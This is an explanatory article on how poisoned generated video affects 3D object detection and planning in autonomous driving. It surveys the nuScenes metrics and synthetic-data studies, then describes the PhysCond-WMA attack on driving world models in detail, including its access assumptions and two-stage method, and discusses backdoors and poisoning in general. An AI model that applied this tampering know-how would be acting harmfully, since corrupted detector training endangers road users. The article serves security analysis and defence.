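# Effect of poisoned synthetic training data on 3D object detection and planning in autonomous driving

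## What generated driving video is and how detection and planning are scored

Autonomous vehicles find other road users with object detectors, neural networks that developers train on labelled road recordings. Some developers also train them on video made by a generative model. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* that rare and dangerous scenes are slow and laborious to collect on real streets. A generative model can produce them on demand. Synthetic training data is poisoned when someone tampers with the video or with the model that makes it. Any damage appears later, in the systems trained on the video. A detector may miss a pedestrian or misplace a lorry, and the planner, the software that chooses the car's path, may then act on the mistake.

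### One frame, from the street to the planner

Suppose a recording car in Boston approaches a delivery van parked 20 metres ahead, with a pedestrian stepping out from behind it. Annotators mark the van and the pedestrian each with a 3D box that gives position, width, length, height and heading. A high-definition map of the same street shows the lane boundaries, the crossing, the stop line and the traffic lights. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) call structured inputs like these "physical conditions" in *When World Models Dream Wrong*, which reports the most direct experiment on tampered driving video.

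The map and the boxes go into a driving world model, a generative model that produces driving video or predicts how a scene will develop. Here it produces a new video with the same layout. The road still bends in the same place and a van still stands 20 metres ahead, but the van may be white instead of blue, and the dry afternoon may have become a wet evening.

The box that set where the generator drew the van also serves as the label, so the developer can add the new frame to the training set without anyone having to label it (this is synthetic augmentation). But the label is only as accurate as the match between the picture and the box. If the generator draws a bus instead of a van, or leaves the van out, the detector still trains on that picture with a box marked as a van.

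A trained detector passes its output to the planner. In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) describe perception as finding moving objects and predicting where they will go. Planning combines those predictions with the car's own position, the traffic rules and the state of the signals, then sends a path and a speed to the controller. The paper adds that end-to-end methods are becoming predominant in planning. In these methods, a network learns to produce a path from sensor data, and any detector is often part of that network rather than a separate program.

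### How a diffusion model draws from a map and boxes

Guo and colleagues describe conditional diffusion as a standard backbone for driving world models. During training, an encoder compresses a real frame into a smaller array of numbers, the latent, which keeps the computing cost down. The training program then mixes random noise into it:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the clean latent, ε is the noise, and ᾱ_t shrinks as the step number t grows, so that late steps hold almost nothing but noise. The network sees the noisy version x_t together with the physical conditions R and any other inputs C, such as a text or a starting image, and has to predict the noise. Training reduces the average of

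‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, R, C)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's prediction. Knowing that a van stands in a certain box makes it easier to guess what lies under the noise, and so the network learns to use the boxes and the map.

To generate video, the program reverses this process, starting from pure noise and repeatedly removing part of the noise it predicts. Guo and colleagues use 25 steps. A decoder then turns the finished latent into an image. Further layers compare neighbouring frames and cameras so that the van stays the same colour over time and between the front and side views. The program uses the conditions, including any errors in them, at every step. The basic loss has no term that measures whether a detector or a person would recognise a van inside the box. The generator learns to draw a recognisable van there only because its training videos mostly matched their boxes.

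Conditions differ in how much they constrain the generated video. Boxes and a map are sparse, so the generator has to fill in everything else. Dream4Drive, a system by Zeng and colleagues, starts from a recorded video instead. It extracts the depth, surface directions and edges of the background, and renders a 3D model of a new object into the scene at a chosen position. This gives the generator much less freedom over where things are and what they look like.

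### The nuScenes recordings

Nearly all the measurements in this field need a shared set of recordings, usually nuScenes, which the company nuTonomy released in full in March 2019 (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019). Two small electric cars recorded it in Boston and Singapore. Each carried six cameras covering the full circle, five radars and one lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The team picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from 15 hours of driving, looking for dense traffic, rare objects and risky situations. The cameras take 12 pictures a second, and annotators labelled two moments per second, called keyframes, by drawing boxes round objects of 23 classes.

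Researchers train on 700 of the scenes and usually report results on another 150, the validation set; the last 150 are for testing. Zeng and colleagues count 28,130 annotated keyframes in the training scenes, or about 40 per scene. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) reports 6,019 keyframes in the validation scenes, with roughly 122,000 annotated objects in range. Each keyframe has six camera images, so the training set contains 168,780 labelled images. When a study says how many "frames" or "samples" of generated video it adds, it could mean keyframes or single images, so it is worth checking which.

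The recordings cover conditions and object classes unevenly. Rain falls in 19.4 per cent of the keyframes, 11.6 per cent were recorded at night, and the most common of the 23 classes has about 10,000 times as many annotations as the rarest. Generated video is meant to fill these gaps. But because some classes have so few annotations, a small number of added frames can make up a sizeable part of the detector's training examples for them.

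### What a detector outputs, and how mAP scores it

The nuScenes detection task uses ten of the classes: cars, trucks, buses, trailers, construction vehicles, pedestrians, motorcycles, bicycles, traffic cones and barriers. For every object it finds, a detector must output the class, a 3D box, a confidence score, a velocity and an attribute, such as whether a person is sitting or standing.

FCOS3D, the detector that Guo and colleagues train, works from one camera image at a time. At each point of a grid laid over the image, it predicts whether an object is there, the object's class, the offset from that point to the object's centre in the image, and the object's depth, size, heading, velocity and attribute. The camera's known geometry then converts the image position and depth into a 3D location. Depth is the hard part because a single image contains no direct measurement of it, so the network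 has to infer it from appearance, such as how large a van looks. It is reasonable to expect that training images whose contents do not match their boxes would disrupt this inference, though this expectation is based on the detector's design, not on a measurement.

The main score is mean average precision (mAP), which is based on precision and recall. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Accepting boxes of lower confidence raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. Caesar and colleagues ignore the parts of the curve where precision or recall is below 10 per cent, because the values there are noisy, and rescale the rest.

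Everything then depends on what counts as a match. Many benchmarks demand that the predicted and the real box overlap by a certain amount. nuScenes asks only that their centres lie close together on the ground, and computes AP four times, for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The reason is practical. A pedestrian takes up so little ground that a prediction slightly to one side has no overlap at all, and camera-based detectors often miss by that much. When Caesar and colleagues tried overlap matching on published detectors, none got above zero on pedestrians and bicycles, so the score could not rank them. The final figure is the average over classes C and distance limits D:

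mAP = (1 / (|C| · |D|)) · Σ_c Σ_d AP_c,d

With ten classes and four distance limits, mAP is an average of 40 numbers. A detector that found every car but placed each one 1.5 metres too far away would fail at the 0.5 and 1 metre limits and could succeed at 2 and 4, so its score for cars could be at most half the maximum. Every class has the same weight, however many objects it has. mAP would fall by one point if AP for bicycles alone fell by ten points, or if AP for all ten classes fell by one point each. A fall in mAP alone therefore does not show whether the detector has become slightly worse at everything or much worse at one class.

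### The nuScenes Detection Score

Because mAP ignores size, heading and speed, Caesar and colleagues combine it with five error types in the nuScenes Detection Score, or NDS. They measure the errors only on predictions that match a real object within 2 metres, and average each over the classes for which it makes sense (a traffic cone has no meaningful heading). The formula is

NDS = (1/10) · [5 · mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

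where the sum runs over the five errors. Half of the score thus comes from finding objects and half from describing them well. Take a detector with an mAP of 0.30 and these invented errors:

| Error | What it measures | Invented value | 1 − min(1, error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | distance between the centres on the ground | 0.80 m | 0.20 |
| Scale | 1 minus the overlap of the boxes, with position and heading aligned | 0.25 | 0.75 |
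| Orientation | difference in heading | 0.60 rad | 0.40 |
| Velocity | difference between the velocities | 1.30 m/s | 0 |
| Attribute | 1 minus the share of correct attributes | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The last column adds up to 2.15, and five times the mAP is 1.50. NDS is a tenth of their total, 3.65, which gives 0.365, usually printed in papers as 36.5. If mAP drops by one point and the errors stay the same, NDS drops by half a point. Increasing the translation error by 10 centimetres lowers NDS by a full point. The velocity error is already above the cap of 1, so doubling it would not change the score.

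Real detectors show the same effects. In the test results that Caesar and colleagues published, the camera-based MonoDIS and the lidar-based PointPillars had nearly the same mAP, 30.4 and 30.5, but MonoDIS had an NDS of 38.4 and PointPillars 45.3. MonoDIS's average position error was 74 centimetres, against 52 for PointPillars, and its velocity error of 1.55 metres per second meant it scored zero for velocity in the NDS formula.

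Readers cannot judge from either figure whether generated video helped or harmed a detector without the real-only baseline, which is the score of the same detector trained only on recorded data. To judge the effect of tampering, they also need the detector's score when trained with unaltered generated video.

### Scoring a planned path

Researchers score planners on the same recordings. In open-loop planning, the program is given a recorded moment and plans the next few seconds, and researchers compare the plan with what the human driver did. The plan doesn't affect how the car or anyone else in the recording moves. In a closed-loop test, the plan moves a simulated car, and the program has to continue planning from the resulting situation. Guo and colleagues score plans over three seconds and report two numbers.

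The L2 error is the average distance in metres between the planned and the recorded path. With two positions per second, three seconds give six pairs of points. If the gaps between them are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 metres, the L2 error is 1.8 divided by 6, or 0.3 metres. As a formula, with p̂_t for the planned position, p_t for the recorded one and T for the number of points:

L2 = (1/T) · Σ_t ‖p̂_t − p_t‖

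The collision rate is the share of planned paths on which the car would overlap a recorded object. If this happens on two paths in 1,000, the rate is 0.2 per cent, and one more such path would raise it to 0.3 per cent, a 50 per cent increase. A large percentage change in the rate can therefore come from only a few paths. How well either score reflects the quality of driving is disputed.

### Input attacks, poisoning and backdoors

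Reports of attacks on driving systems often conflate several different kinds. The 2025 edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), separates them.

An evasion attack alters the input to a finished model and leaves its training alone. For example, someone puts stickers on a stop sign, and a detector that otherwise works well classifies it as a yield sign. The detector works as well as before once the stickers are removed.

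Poisoning happens during training. In what Vassilev and colleagues call availability poisoning, the attacker inserts or changes training examples so that the model performs worse overall. They consider this usually detectable because standard performance measures fall sharply, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues think it unlikely for the same reason that such a model would reach production vehicles. The argument holds for a large drop but is weaker for a small one, especially when a developer has just added new generated video and has no firm idea of what the score should have been.

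A backdoor also comes from poisoned training data, but the model behaves normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. For example, an attacker might make a detector miss any vehicle that carries a certain sticker. Average scores on ordinary validation scenes stay high because those scenes do not contain the sticker, which is why Fernández Llorca and colleagues rate backdoors as the more severe threat. The attacker has to poison the training data and later put the trigger where the car's sensors will pick it up.

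The taxonomy also distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most send it inputs and look at the outputs. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the training examples but not the labels. Tampering with generated video fits this definition if the attacker changes the picture but not the box, although the unchanged label may then be false.

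When Fernández Llorca and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024, they knew of no poisoning incident involving autonomous vehicles. The real cases that Vassilev and colleagues list, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay and Google's spam filter, all involve other kinds of systems that kept learning from material outsiders supplied.

### Where tampering can enter

Anyone with access to a developer's files could alter finished images directly, without using a generator. Generated video adds other ways to poison the training data.

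One way to attack is through the conditions given to the generator. The attacker changes the map, the boxes or the numerical features that the generator computes from them, and the unmodified generator then produces different video. Guo and colleagues attack this way, with white-box access and without retraining anything. This is an input attack on the generator, but it poisons the detector that later trains on the video, which is one reason the two kinds of attack are easy to confuse here.

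An attacker can also poison the generator's own training data. This may leave a backdoor in the generator, so that it makes ordinary video unless its inputs contain a trigger, in which case the video is faulty. The developer's recordings, maps and boxes can all be clean, because the fault is already in the generator. Developers and researchers routinely use generators that others have trained. Guo and colleagues, for example, used two generators, training DriveDreamer themselves and taking the published parameters of DriveDreamer2. Vassilev and colleagues warn that relying on pre-trained models increases exposure to such attacks. A supplier, or someone who breaks into the supplier's systems, could also change the parameters directly, which the taxonomy lists separately as model poisoning.

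Tampering can also start in the data used to train an augmenter, a generative model that a developer trains or adapts on their own examples to produce more of them. If a few of the original examples carry a trigger, the detector is trained on those as well as on the augmenter's output. The generated examples might reproduce the trigger, which would increase the number of poisoned examples, or they might lose it, which would leave the poisoned originals as a smaller share of a larger training set.

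## 2023 to 2025: generated video as training data for detectors

In 2023 and 2024, several groups reported that adding generated images or video to the training data raised detection scores by 0.7 to 3.6 mAP points. Zeng and colleagues challenged these results in October 2025, when they found that a detector improved about as much from training longer on real recordings alone.

According to *SubjectDrive* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2024), the earliest generators of training data for detectors, BEVGen and BEVControl, made still images of street scenes. The next generators made video, which suited newer detectors that combine data from several moments in time.

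### DriveDreamer, 2023

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), from the company GigaAI and Tsinghua University, built *DriveDreamer* on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a general image generator. They kept its parameters fixed and trained new layers that take in the map, the object boxes and a text description. DriveDreamer can also predict the car's own path.

For the detection test, they picked 4,000 samples at random from the nuScenes training set and used each sample's map and boxes to generate new images for several cameras. They enlarged these images from 768 to 1,600 pixels wide to match the original recordings. They then trained two detectors on the new and recorded images together for 12 epochs (full passes through the training data).

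The same 4,000 samples helped BEVFusion more than FCOS3D. FCOS3D, the single-image detector that Guo and colleagues later trained on altered video, rose from 30.2 to 30.9 mAP and from 38.1 to 38.3 NDS. BEVFusion, which converts sensor data into a shared view from above, rose from 32.8 to 35.8 mAP and from 37.6 to 39.5 NDS, so its mAP gain was about four times as large. FCOS3D's 0.7-point gain in mAP would by itself add 0.35 to NDS, but its NDS rose by only 0.2, so its errors in position, size, heading, velocity and attribute cannot have improved overall.

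Each sample presumably corresponds to a keyframe, since it yielded images for several cameras. If so, the generated data enlarged the training set by 14 per cent, and training for 12 epochs therefore took 14 per cent more steps. Wang and colleagues report no run on real data alone with the same number of steps, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

### DriveDreamer-2 and its detector

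*DriveDreamer-2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) generates driving video from a written request, such as a car cutting in on a rainy day. A version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task turns the request into a short program that computes the paths of the vehicles and pedestrians. One diffusion model then draws a map to fit those paths, and another turns the map and bounding boxes into video.

For the detection experiment, Zhao and colleagues generated new video from the maps and bounding boxes of the whole nuScenes training set and combined it with the original recordings. They tested the effect of adding new versions of scenes already in the training set. They did not use any of the invented scenes, so the experiment does not show whether generating specific rare events would help a detector.

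The detector was StreamPETR, which carries information about objects over from earlier frames. It scored 31.7 mAP and 43.5 NDS when trained on recordings alone. Adding video generated from a recorded starting image raised the scores to 32.6 mAP and 45.2 NDS. Adding video generated without a starting image instead raised them to 32.9 mAP and 45.4 NDS.

These figures are easy to misattribute because DriveDreamer and DriveDreamer-2 have similar names. In the DriveDreamer-2 detection experiment, 31.7 and 43.5 are the baseline scores for StreamPETR trained only on real data. The FCOS3D scores come from the 2023 DriveDreamer paper, and FCOS3D does not appear in the DriveDreamer-2 experiment.

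NDS rose by more than mAP because the detector also estimated the objects' properties more accurately. For video without a starting image, the 1.2-point gain in mAP accounts for 0.6 of the 1.9-point rise in NDS. The heading error fell from 0.679 to 0.615 radians, which added 0.64 points, and the velocity error fell from 0.330 to 0.304 metres per second, which added 0.26. Reduced errors in position, size or attribute must account for the remaining 0.4.

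Video generated without a starting image gave slightly higher detection scores than video generated with one, even though it was less realistic as measured by FID. This common measure of realism is a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. The FID was 25.0 without a starting image and 11.2 with one. Zhao and colleagues attribute the higher detection scores to variety, since a video that begins from a recorded image closely resembles the recording. The evidence is weak, because the difference is only 0.3 mAP and they give a single score for each setting. Still, a good FID clearly does not guarantee that a video is useful for training, and the same caution applies to using FID to check video for tampering.

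### Panacea, SubjectDrive and MagicDrive

Huang and colleagues asked whether the benefit keeps growing with more generated video. They began with Panacea, an existing generator that works from text and a scene layout, and found that cars generated from the same bounding box looked much alike even when the background changed. Their system, SubjectDrive, extends Panacea with reference pictures of vehicles so that the same box can produce many different cars. Some of these pictures come from nuScenes and others from CompCars, an outside collection.

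They trained StreamPETR at a resolution of 512 by 256 pixels, with these results:

| Generated samples added | Panacea: mAP / NDS | SubjectDrive: mAP / NDS |
|---|---|---|
| none | 34.5 / 46.9 | 34.5 / 46.9 |
| 23,000 | 37.1 / 49.2 | 37.1 / 49.2 |
| 46,000 | 37.3 / 49.3 | 37.7 / 49.5 |
| 69,000 | 37.1 / 49.4 | 38.1 / 50.2 |

Nearly all of Panacea's benefit came with the first 23,000 samples. SubjectDrive's scores kept rising, and at 69,000 samples they slightly exceeded the 37.8 mAP and 49.5 NDS that the detector reached when aided by 93,000 real images from nuImages, a related dataset. The two systems have identical detection and tracking scores at 23,000 samples, so both rows may come from a single run.

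The real-only baseline here is 2.8 mAP points higher than the one in the DriveDreamer-2 experiment, although both groups used StreamPETR with the same ResNet-50 image network. That difference is more than twice the gain Zhao and colleagues reported from generated video. Image size and other training details evidently have a large effect on mAP, so the gain from generated video has to be measured against a baseline trained with the same set-up.

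Huang and colleagues also trained the detector on generated video alone and tested it on real recordings. It scored 22.5 mAP when trained on Panacea's video and 28.0 on SubjectDrive's, compared with 34.5 when trained on recordings. In the reverse test, a detector trained on recordings reached an NDS of 36.3 on SubjectDrive's versions of the validation scenes and 46.9 on the original recordings. Unfamiliar textures may explain part of this gap, as may objects that the generator drew badly, in the wrong place or not at all, but the test cannot distinguish between these causes. If such objects explain any of the gap, some labels are wrong even in video that nobody has tampered with.

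The same comparison lists MagicDrive, another generator from 2023, at 35.4 mAP and 39.8 NDS, and DriveDreamer at 35.8 mAP and 39.5 NDS. The DriveDreamer figures are the BEVFusion scores from 2023, which improved on BEVFusion's own baseline. A reader could easily take both generators' figures for StreamPETR scores and conclude that the generators had lowered the detector's NDS by seven points.

The comparison does not name the detector used for MagicDrive or give a real-only baseline, but the detector was almost certainly not StreamPETR. The five error terms contribute 22.1 points to MagicDrive's NDS, close to the 21.6 points for BEVFusion with DriveDreamer's images and well below the 29.7 points for StreamPETR trained on recordings. MagicDrive's figures therefore cannot show whether its images helped more or less than Panacea's. The row for WoVoGen, another generator, is not comparable either,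 because it covers only cars, trucks and buses.

### The same training time for everyone

Zeng and colleagues object to the way most of these experiments were set up. Developers usually trained the detector on generated data first and then again on recordings, so it went through twice as many epochs as the real-only baseline. Detectors often improve with longer training, whatever the data. The obvious check is to give the baseline twice as many epochs too, and this is what they did:

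| Training data | Epochs | mAP | NDS | Velocity error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | normal | 34.5 | 46.9 | 0.291 |
| Recordings and 420 Dream4Drive samples | normal | 36.1 | 47.8 | 0.289 |
| Recordings only | double | 38.4 | 50.4 | 0.277 |
| Recordings and Panacea | double | 37.1 | 49.2 | 0.273 |
| Recordings and SubjectDrive | double | 38.1 | 50.2 | 0.264 |
| Recordings and 420 Dream4Drive samples | double | 38.7 | 50.6 | 0.268 |

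Training a detector for twice as many epochs on recordings alone raised its mAP by 3.9 points. That is more than generated video had appeared to add, which was 3.6 points for SubjectDrive's 69,000 samples and 2.6 for Panacea's video. When training length was equal, the detector trained with Panacea's video scored 1.3 points lower in mAP and 1.2 points lower in NDS than the one trained on recordings alone.

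The rows above can be compared because they share a detector and an image size. The original comparison also lists DriveDreamer, MagicDrive and WoVoGen under double training, but those rows can't be used, for the reasons already given. The criticism of double training doesn't apply to DriveDreamer, because Wang and colleagues mixed their generated images with the recordings and trained for 12 epochs in total.

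Even the usable rows come from more than one laboratory. The scores for Panacea and SubjectDrive are identical to those Huang and colleagues had published, and Zeng and colleagues do not describe retraining the detectors. The claim that these detectors had double the training also comes from Zeng and colleagues, as Huang and colleagues give no number of epochs with the scores. SubjectDrive's deficit of 0.3 mAP is small enough to be due to differences between the two groups' set-ups, but Panacea's larger deficit is harder to explain that way.

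Epochs are also an imperfect measure of training when data sets differ in size. If the detector saw each of the 69,000 SubjectDrive samples as often as each of the 28,130 recorded keyframes, it took about three and a half times as many training steps as the normal baseline. Even the doubled baseline would then have had less training than the detector trained with SubjectDrive data, which would strengthen the criticism.

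Longer training on recordings can account for the gains in mAP and NDS, but not for all the effects of SubjectDrive's video. Trackers follow each object through time, and their usual score, AMOTA, rises when they make fewer mistakes. Zeng and colleagues give SubjectDrive an AMOTA of 33.7, below the 34.1 of double-length training on recordings, but that score is for 23,000 generated samples. Huang and colleagues reported 37.2 with 69,000 samples, the setting behind SubjectDrive's detection scores in Zeng and colleagues' study. The velocity errors in the table also slightly favour generated video.

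### How Dream4Drive adds an object

Dream4Drive adds 3D models, which Zeng and colleagues call assets, to recorded video. It makes these models from ordinary pictures. A segmentation program cuts an object out of a picture, an image generator draws it from other angles, and a third program builds a 3D model from these views. This method is useful for vehicles that are half hidden in the original picture.

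Next, a language model that can interpret video searches for a scene with a clear, straight path for the object in front of, behind or beside the car, and proposes a starting position in metres from the car. A person checks the position and corrects the object's heading. The object then moves in a straight line through the scene.

For each frame and camera, the program uses the camera's known position and optics to render the 3D model, producing a picture of the object and a mask of its exact outline. The generator takes both, along with the geometry of the background, and draws the finished frame, including the shadows and reflections that a pasted object would lack.

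The label stays accurate because the program uses the same position and size to determine both the inserted object's 3D box and the pixels it covers. The generator starts with the object drawn at the right size and angle, and its training includes an extra penalty for errors inside the object's outline. Since the background closely follows the recording, the annotators' boxes for other objects should mostly remain valid.

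Generated frames still don't match real ones perfectly. A detector trained on recordings scored 47.9 NDS on the real validation set, but 39.1 when Zeng and colleagues regenerated the whole set. An object inserted close to the cameras can also hide others behind it. Zeng and colleagues found that close insertions helped less than distant ones (39.7 mAP against 40.5), and suggest that the new object interferes with training on the ones it blocks. If the hidden objects keep their labels, the detector is trained to find objects that aren't visible.

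### What 420 samples achieved

Zeng and colleagues made the 420 samples from seven scenes. They inserted an object from each of the ten nuScenes classes into each scene, one object per video, and took six keyframes from each of the 70 resulting videos. The number of samples is 1.5 per cent of the number of recorded keyframes. Making the set took less than three hours, including about five minutes of human work.

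At the resolution used in the earlier comparison, these samples raised mAP by 1.6 points at normal training length, but by only 0.3 at double length. The benefit was larger with images of 768 by 512 pixels:

| Training length | Recordings only: mAP / NDS | Pasted objects: mAP / NDS | Dream4Drive: mAP / NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.1 / 47.9 | 40.1 / 51.3 | 40.7 / 52.0 |
| Double | 42.2 / 53.2 | 42.9 / 54.0 | 43.6 / 54.3 |
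| Triple | 43.1 / 53.6 | 43.1 / 54.2 | 44.5 / 55.0 |

"Pasted objects" are rendered 3D models that the program placed on the recorded frames without having the generator redraw them. At normal length they already gave 4.0 of the 4.6 points, so most of that gain came from having extra, correctly labelled objects in the scene. The generator made more difference at triple length, where pasted objects no longer raised mAP but redrawn ones still added 1.4 points. In the double and triple runs, however, pasted objects gave a lower heading error than redrawn ones. Zeng and colleagues think this is because pasted objects line up exactly with their boxes, which suggests that redrawing slightly reduces accuracy.

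They tried two other random sets of seven scenes, and mAP differed by at most 0.2 points across the three sets. This is a rough estimate of how much scores vary by chance, and it may be too low because all three sets share the same recordings and method. By that estimate, the gains at high resolution are real, but the 0.3-point gain at low resolution and double length is barely larger than the variation between sets.

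Detection of some classes can also get worse even when the average improves. At triple length, average precision rose by 4.1 points for buses, 3.6 for trailers and 3.2 for construction vehicles, but fell by 1.5 points for bicycles and 1.1 for barriers.

### More generated scenes, lower scores

Zeng and colleagues then increased the number of scenes with inserted objects from 7 to 14 and then 35. Scores fell with each increase, at every training length. At double length, mAP fell from 43.6 to 43.1 and then to 42.3, almost the same as the 42.2 from recordings alone. NDS fell from 54.3 to 53.1, just below the 53.2 from recordings alone. If they used the same procedure throughout, 35 scenes correspond to 2,100 samples, only about 7 per cent of the number of recorded keyframes.

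Their explanation is that the edited scenes differ from ordinary traffic, so adding many of them dilutes the examples that resemble the validation set. The kind of video also matters. When they kept the original 420 samples and added 420 versions of them with changes such as rain or darkness, mAP rose slightly, from 43.6 to 44.2 at double length. Some later systems choose generated data more selectively. *DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026), for example, uses feedback from the detector to decide what to generate next.

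Unaltered generated video can therefore lower a detector's scores by replacing useful training on recordings or by adding too many unusual scenes. A one-point drop in mAP does not by itself indicate tampering, and a comparison with unaltered video isolates the effect of an attack only if both runs use the same detector, generator, amount of video and number of training steps.

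## February 2026: an attack that alters the generated video

In February 2026, Guo and colleagues published an attack that makes a driving world model generate the wrong content while the video still looks realistic. They named it PhysCond-WMA, short for Physical-Conditioned World Model Attack, and tested it on DriveDreamer and DriveDreamer-2. In one altered video, a green traffic light turned red. In another, an oncoming bus became a truck. In a third, a vehicle changed speed and had vanished by the last frame.

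### What the attacker needs

Guo and colleagues assume the attacker has white-box access to the generator's weights and can therefore compute its gradients. A gradient measures how a small change in one number would affect the result, so the attacker can work out which changes will bring the video closer to what they want. The attacker then slightly alters the features that the generator computes from the map and the 3D boxes, without retraining the generator.

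Researchers often assume this much access. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026), a paper on attacking software that builds road maps from sensor data, calls white-box access the standard upper-bound setting for security tests. It also argues that the assumption is realistic because developers increasingly build on published architectures and pre-trained parameters. The version of DriveDreamer-2 that Guo and colleagues attacked is published in this way. Some attacks may need less access. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) lists CtrlAttack, an attack on image-to-video generators that also had high success rates without access to the weights.

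Knowing the weights may not be enough to carry out PhysCond-WMA, however. In the pseudocode in Guo and colleagues' supplement, the corrections go into the generator's noise estimate at each step, and no separate line updates the map or box features. Someone who could only send a developer a doctored map file might therefore be unable to carry out the attack, but someone who runs the generation software, or has modified it, could.

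The attack doesn't change anything on the street either. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review, describes PhysCond-WMA as a digital attack on the generator's inputs and warns against reading it as evidence that anyone moved real objects. A survey, *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), distinguishes PhysCond-WMA from attacks on perception because it changes the future a model predicts, not only what the model observes now.

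### Three aims, two stages

The attack aims to move the video's content towards a target while keeping the disturbance small and preserving the video's quality. To create the target, Guo and colleagues took a clean frame and used an image-editing model to add an object, such as a silver car in the nearest lane or a yellow "SLOW DOWN" sign beside the road. They also ran an untargeted version, which only has to make the content wrong in some way. They tested only images as targets, not text or video.

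The second and third aims conflict, since pushing hard towards the target can ruin the picture. The attack therefore deals with them in turn during the 25 generation steps. The first stage holds a diffusion loss below a threshold:

L_diff(x_t, x_t^att) < τ

Here x_t^att is the disturbed version of the latent x_t, and τ is the threshold. This keeps the disturbed video close to what the generator would normally produce.

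The second stage uses the remaining steps to steer the content towards the target, while still penalising any loss of quality. The best direction can vary between steps, so the attack smooths the gradients by carrying over part of the earlier ones. Guo and colleagues say this lets the change in meaning build up steadily and stay consistent between frames.

A low threshold produced the best-looking videos, but the optimisation tended to get stuck before the second stage could change much. When the threshold was high, the first stage degraded the video so much that the second could not reach the target.

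Guo and colleagues then removed parts of the attack to see what each contributed. These are their results for DriveDreamer-2, where people judged whether the attack succeeded. FVD is the video counterpart of FID, so a lower score means more realistic video.

| Version of the attack | Untargeted: success / FVD | Targeted: success / FVD |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.04 / 85.4 | 0.03 / 85.1 |
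| Second stage only | 0.06 / 96.9 | 0.11 / 105.0 |
| Both stages, map only | 0.21 / 76.9 | 0.40 / 77.1 |
| Both stages, boxes only | 0.25 / 78.1 | 0.39 / 76.4 |
| Both stages, map and boxes | 0.32 / 77.3 | 0.55 / 75.7 |

Neither stage achieves much alone. With only the first stage, ordinary denoising removes most of the disturbance, so the video looks normal and keeps its meaning. The second stage starts from a bad position if the first is skipped, and pushing the video toward the target then mostly damages the picture.

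This explanation doesn't fit the FVD score for the first stage, which is supposed to protect quality. FVD was worse with that stage alone (about 85) than with the full attack (about 76). FVD may vary by several points from one small set of videos to another, in which case the differences of one or two points in the lower rows mean very little.

Attacking only the map affected the road, for example by producing a wrong road sign. Attacking only the boxes changed objects or made them look implausible. In the targeted case, the success rates of these two attacks differed by one video in 100, so neither input is clearly more vulnerable. Attacking both inputs raised targeted success by 15 videos in 100. In the untargeted case, attacking both succeeded on seven more videos in 100 than attacking only the boxes, a difference that could easily be chance with samples of this size.

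### How realistic the altered videos were

In the targeted setting, Guo and colleagues report these scores:

| Generator | FID: unaltered → altered | FVD: unaltered → altered |
|---|---|---|
| DriveDreamer | 52.6 → 54.1 (+2.9%) | 452.0 → 474.3 (+4.9%) |
| DriveDreamer-2 | 18.4 → 20.5 (+11.4%) | 74.9 → 75.7 (+1.1%) |

They conclude that the attack largely preserves visual quality. That conclusion depends on the scores for unaltered video, but all four match, to the decimal place, scores that the generators' developers had already published for other set-ups.

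Wang and colleagues reported 52.6 and 452.0 in 2023 for a DriveDreamer trained on video of 192 by 128 pixels. Guo and colleagues trained their own copy and measured quality at 448 by 256. Zhao and colleagues reported 18.4 and 74.9 for DriveDreamer-2 when it was given a recorded front-camera video. All four figures exactly match those Guo and colleagues give for unaltered video. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so Guo and colleagues probably copied the figures instead of measuring unaltered video themselves.

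If they did, the table mixes the effect of the attack with the effect of a different set-up, and the true loss of quality could be smaller or much larger. Guo and colleagues say they ran DriveDreamer with an image as its starting condition. If they ran DriveDreamer-2 the same way, the right baseline is Zhao and colleagues' scores for that mode, an FID of 11.2 and an FVD of 55.7. The altered videos would then be 83 per cent worse on FID and 36 per cent worse on FVD.

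Set-up can have an effect of that size. Liang, Kong and colleagues (2025) measured an FVD of 127.1 for unaltered DriveDreamer-2 in *WorldLens*, a benchmark for driving world models. That is 52 points above the figure in the table, while the attack supposedly added 0.8.

Even a correctly measured FVD would be a poor test for this kind of tampering. In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) compared two sets of distorted videos. Warping every frame mildly gave an FVD of 317.1. Warping the frames slightly less, but each one differently, caused severe flicker that people noticed easily, yet FVD improved to 310.5. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) attributes this to the action-recognition network that the standard FVD uses to describe videos. The score becomes more sensitive to flicker with a different network.

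PhysCond-WMA produces changes that develop across frames, which FVD is worst at detecting. Neither FID nor FVD measures whether a picture matches its map or boxes, so replacing a bus with a sharp, convincing truck would hardly change either score.

### How people and GPT-5 judged success

Since no standard measure of success existed for attacks on world models, Guo and colleagues devised one. A rater gives each of the six camera views three scores, using steps of 0.2 from 0 (best) to 1 (worst):

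- The semantic score rates how clearly one can recognise vehicles, pedestrians, lights, signs and lane markings.
- The logical score rates whether motion is continuous and physically plausible, without objects jumping or disappearing.
- The decision score rates whether the recording car responds safely to hazards. It is 0.2 if no hazard appears.

The rater averages each score over the six cameras and then averages the three results. The attack counts as successful if this final average is above 0.5. The attack success rate is the percentage of successful attacks among the 100 videos in each setting.

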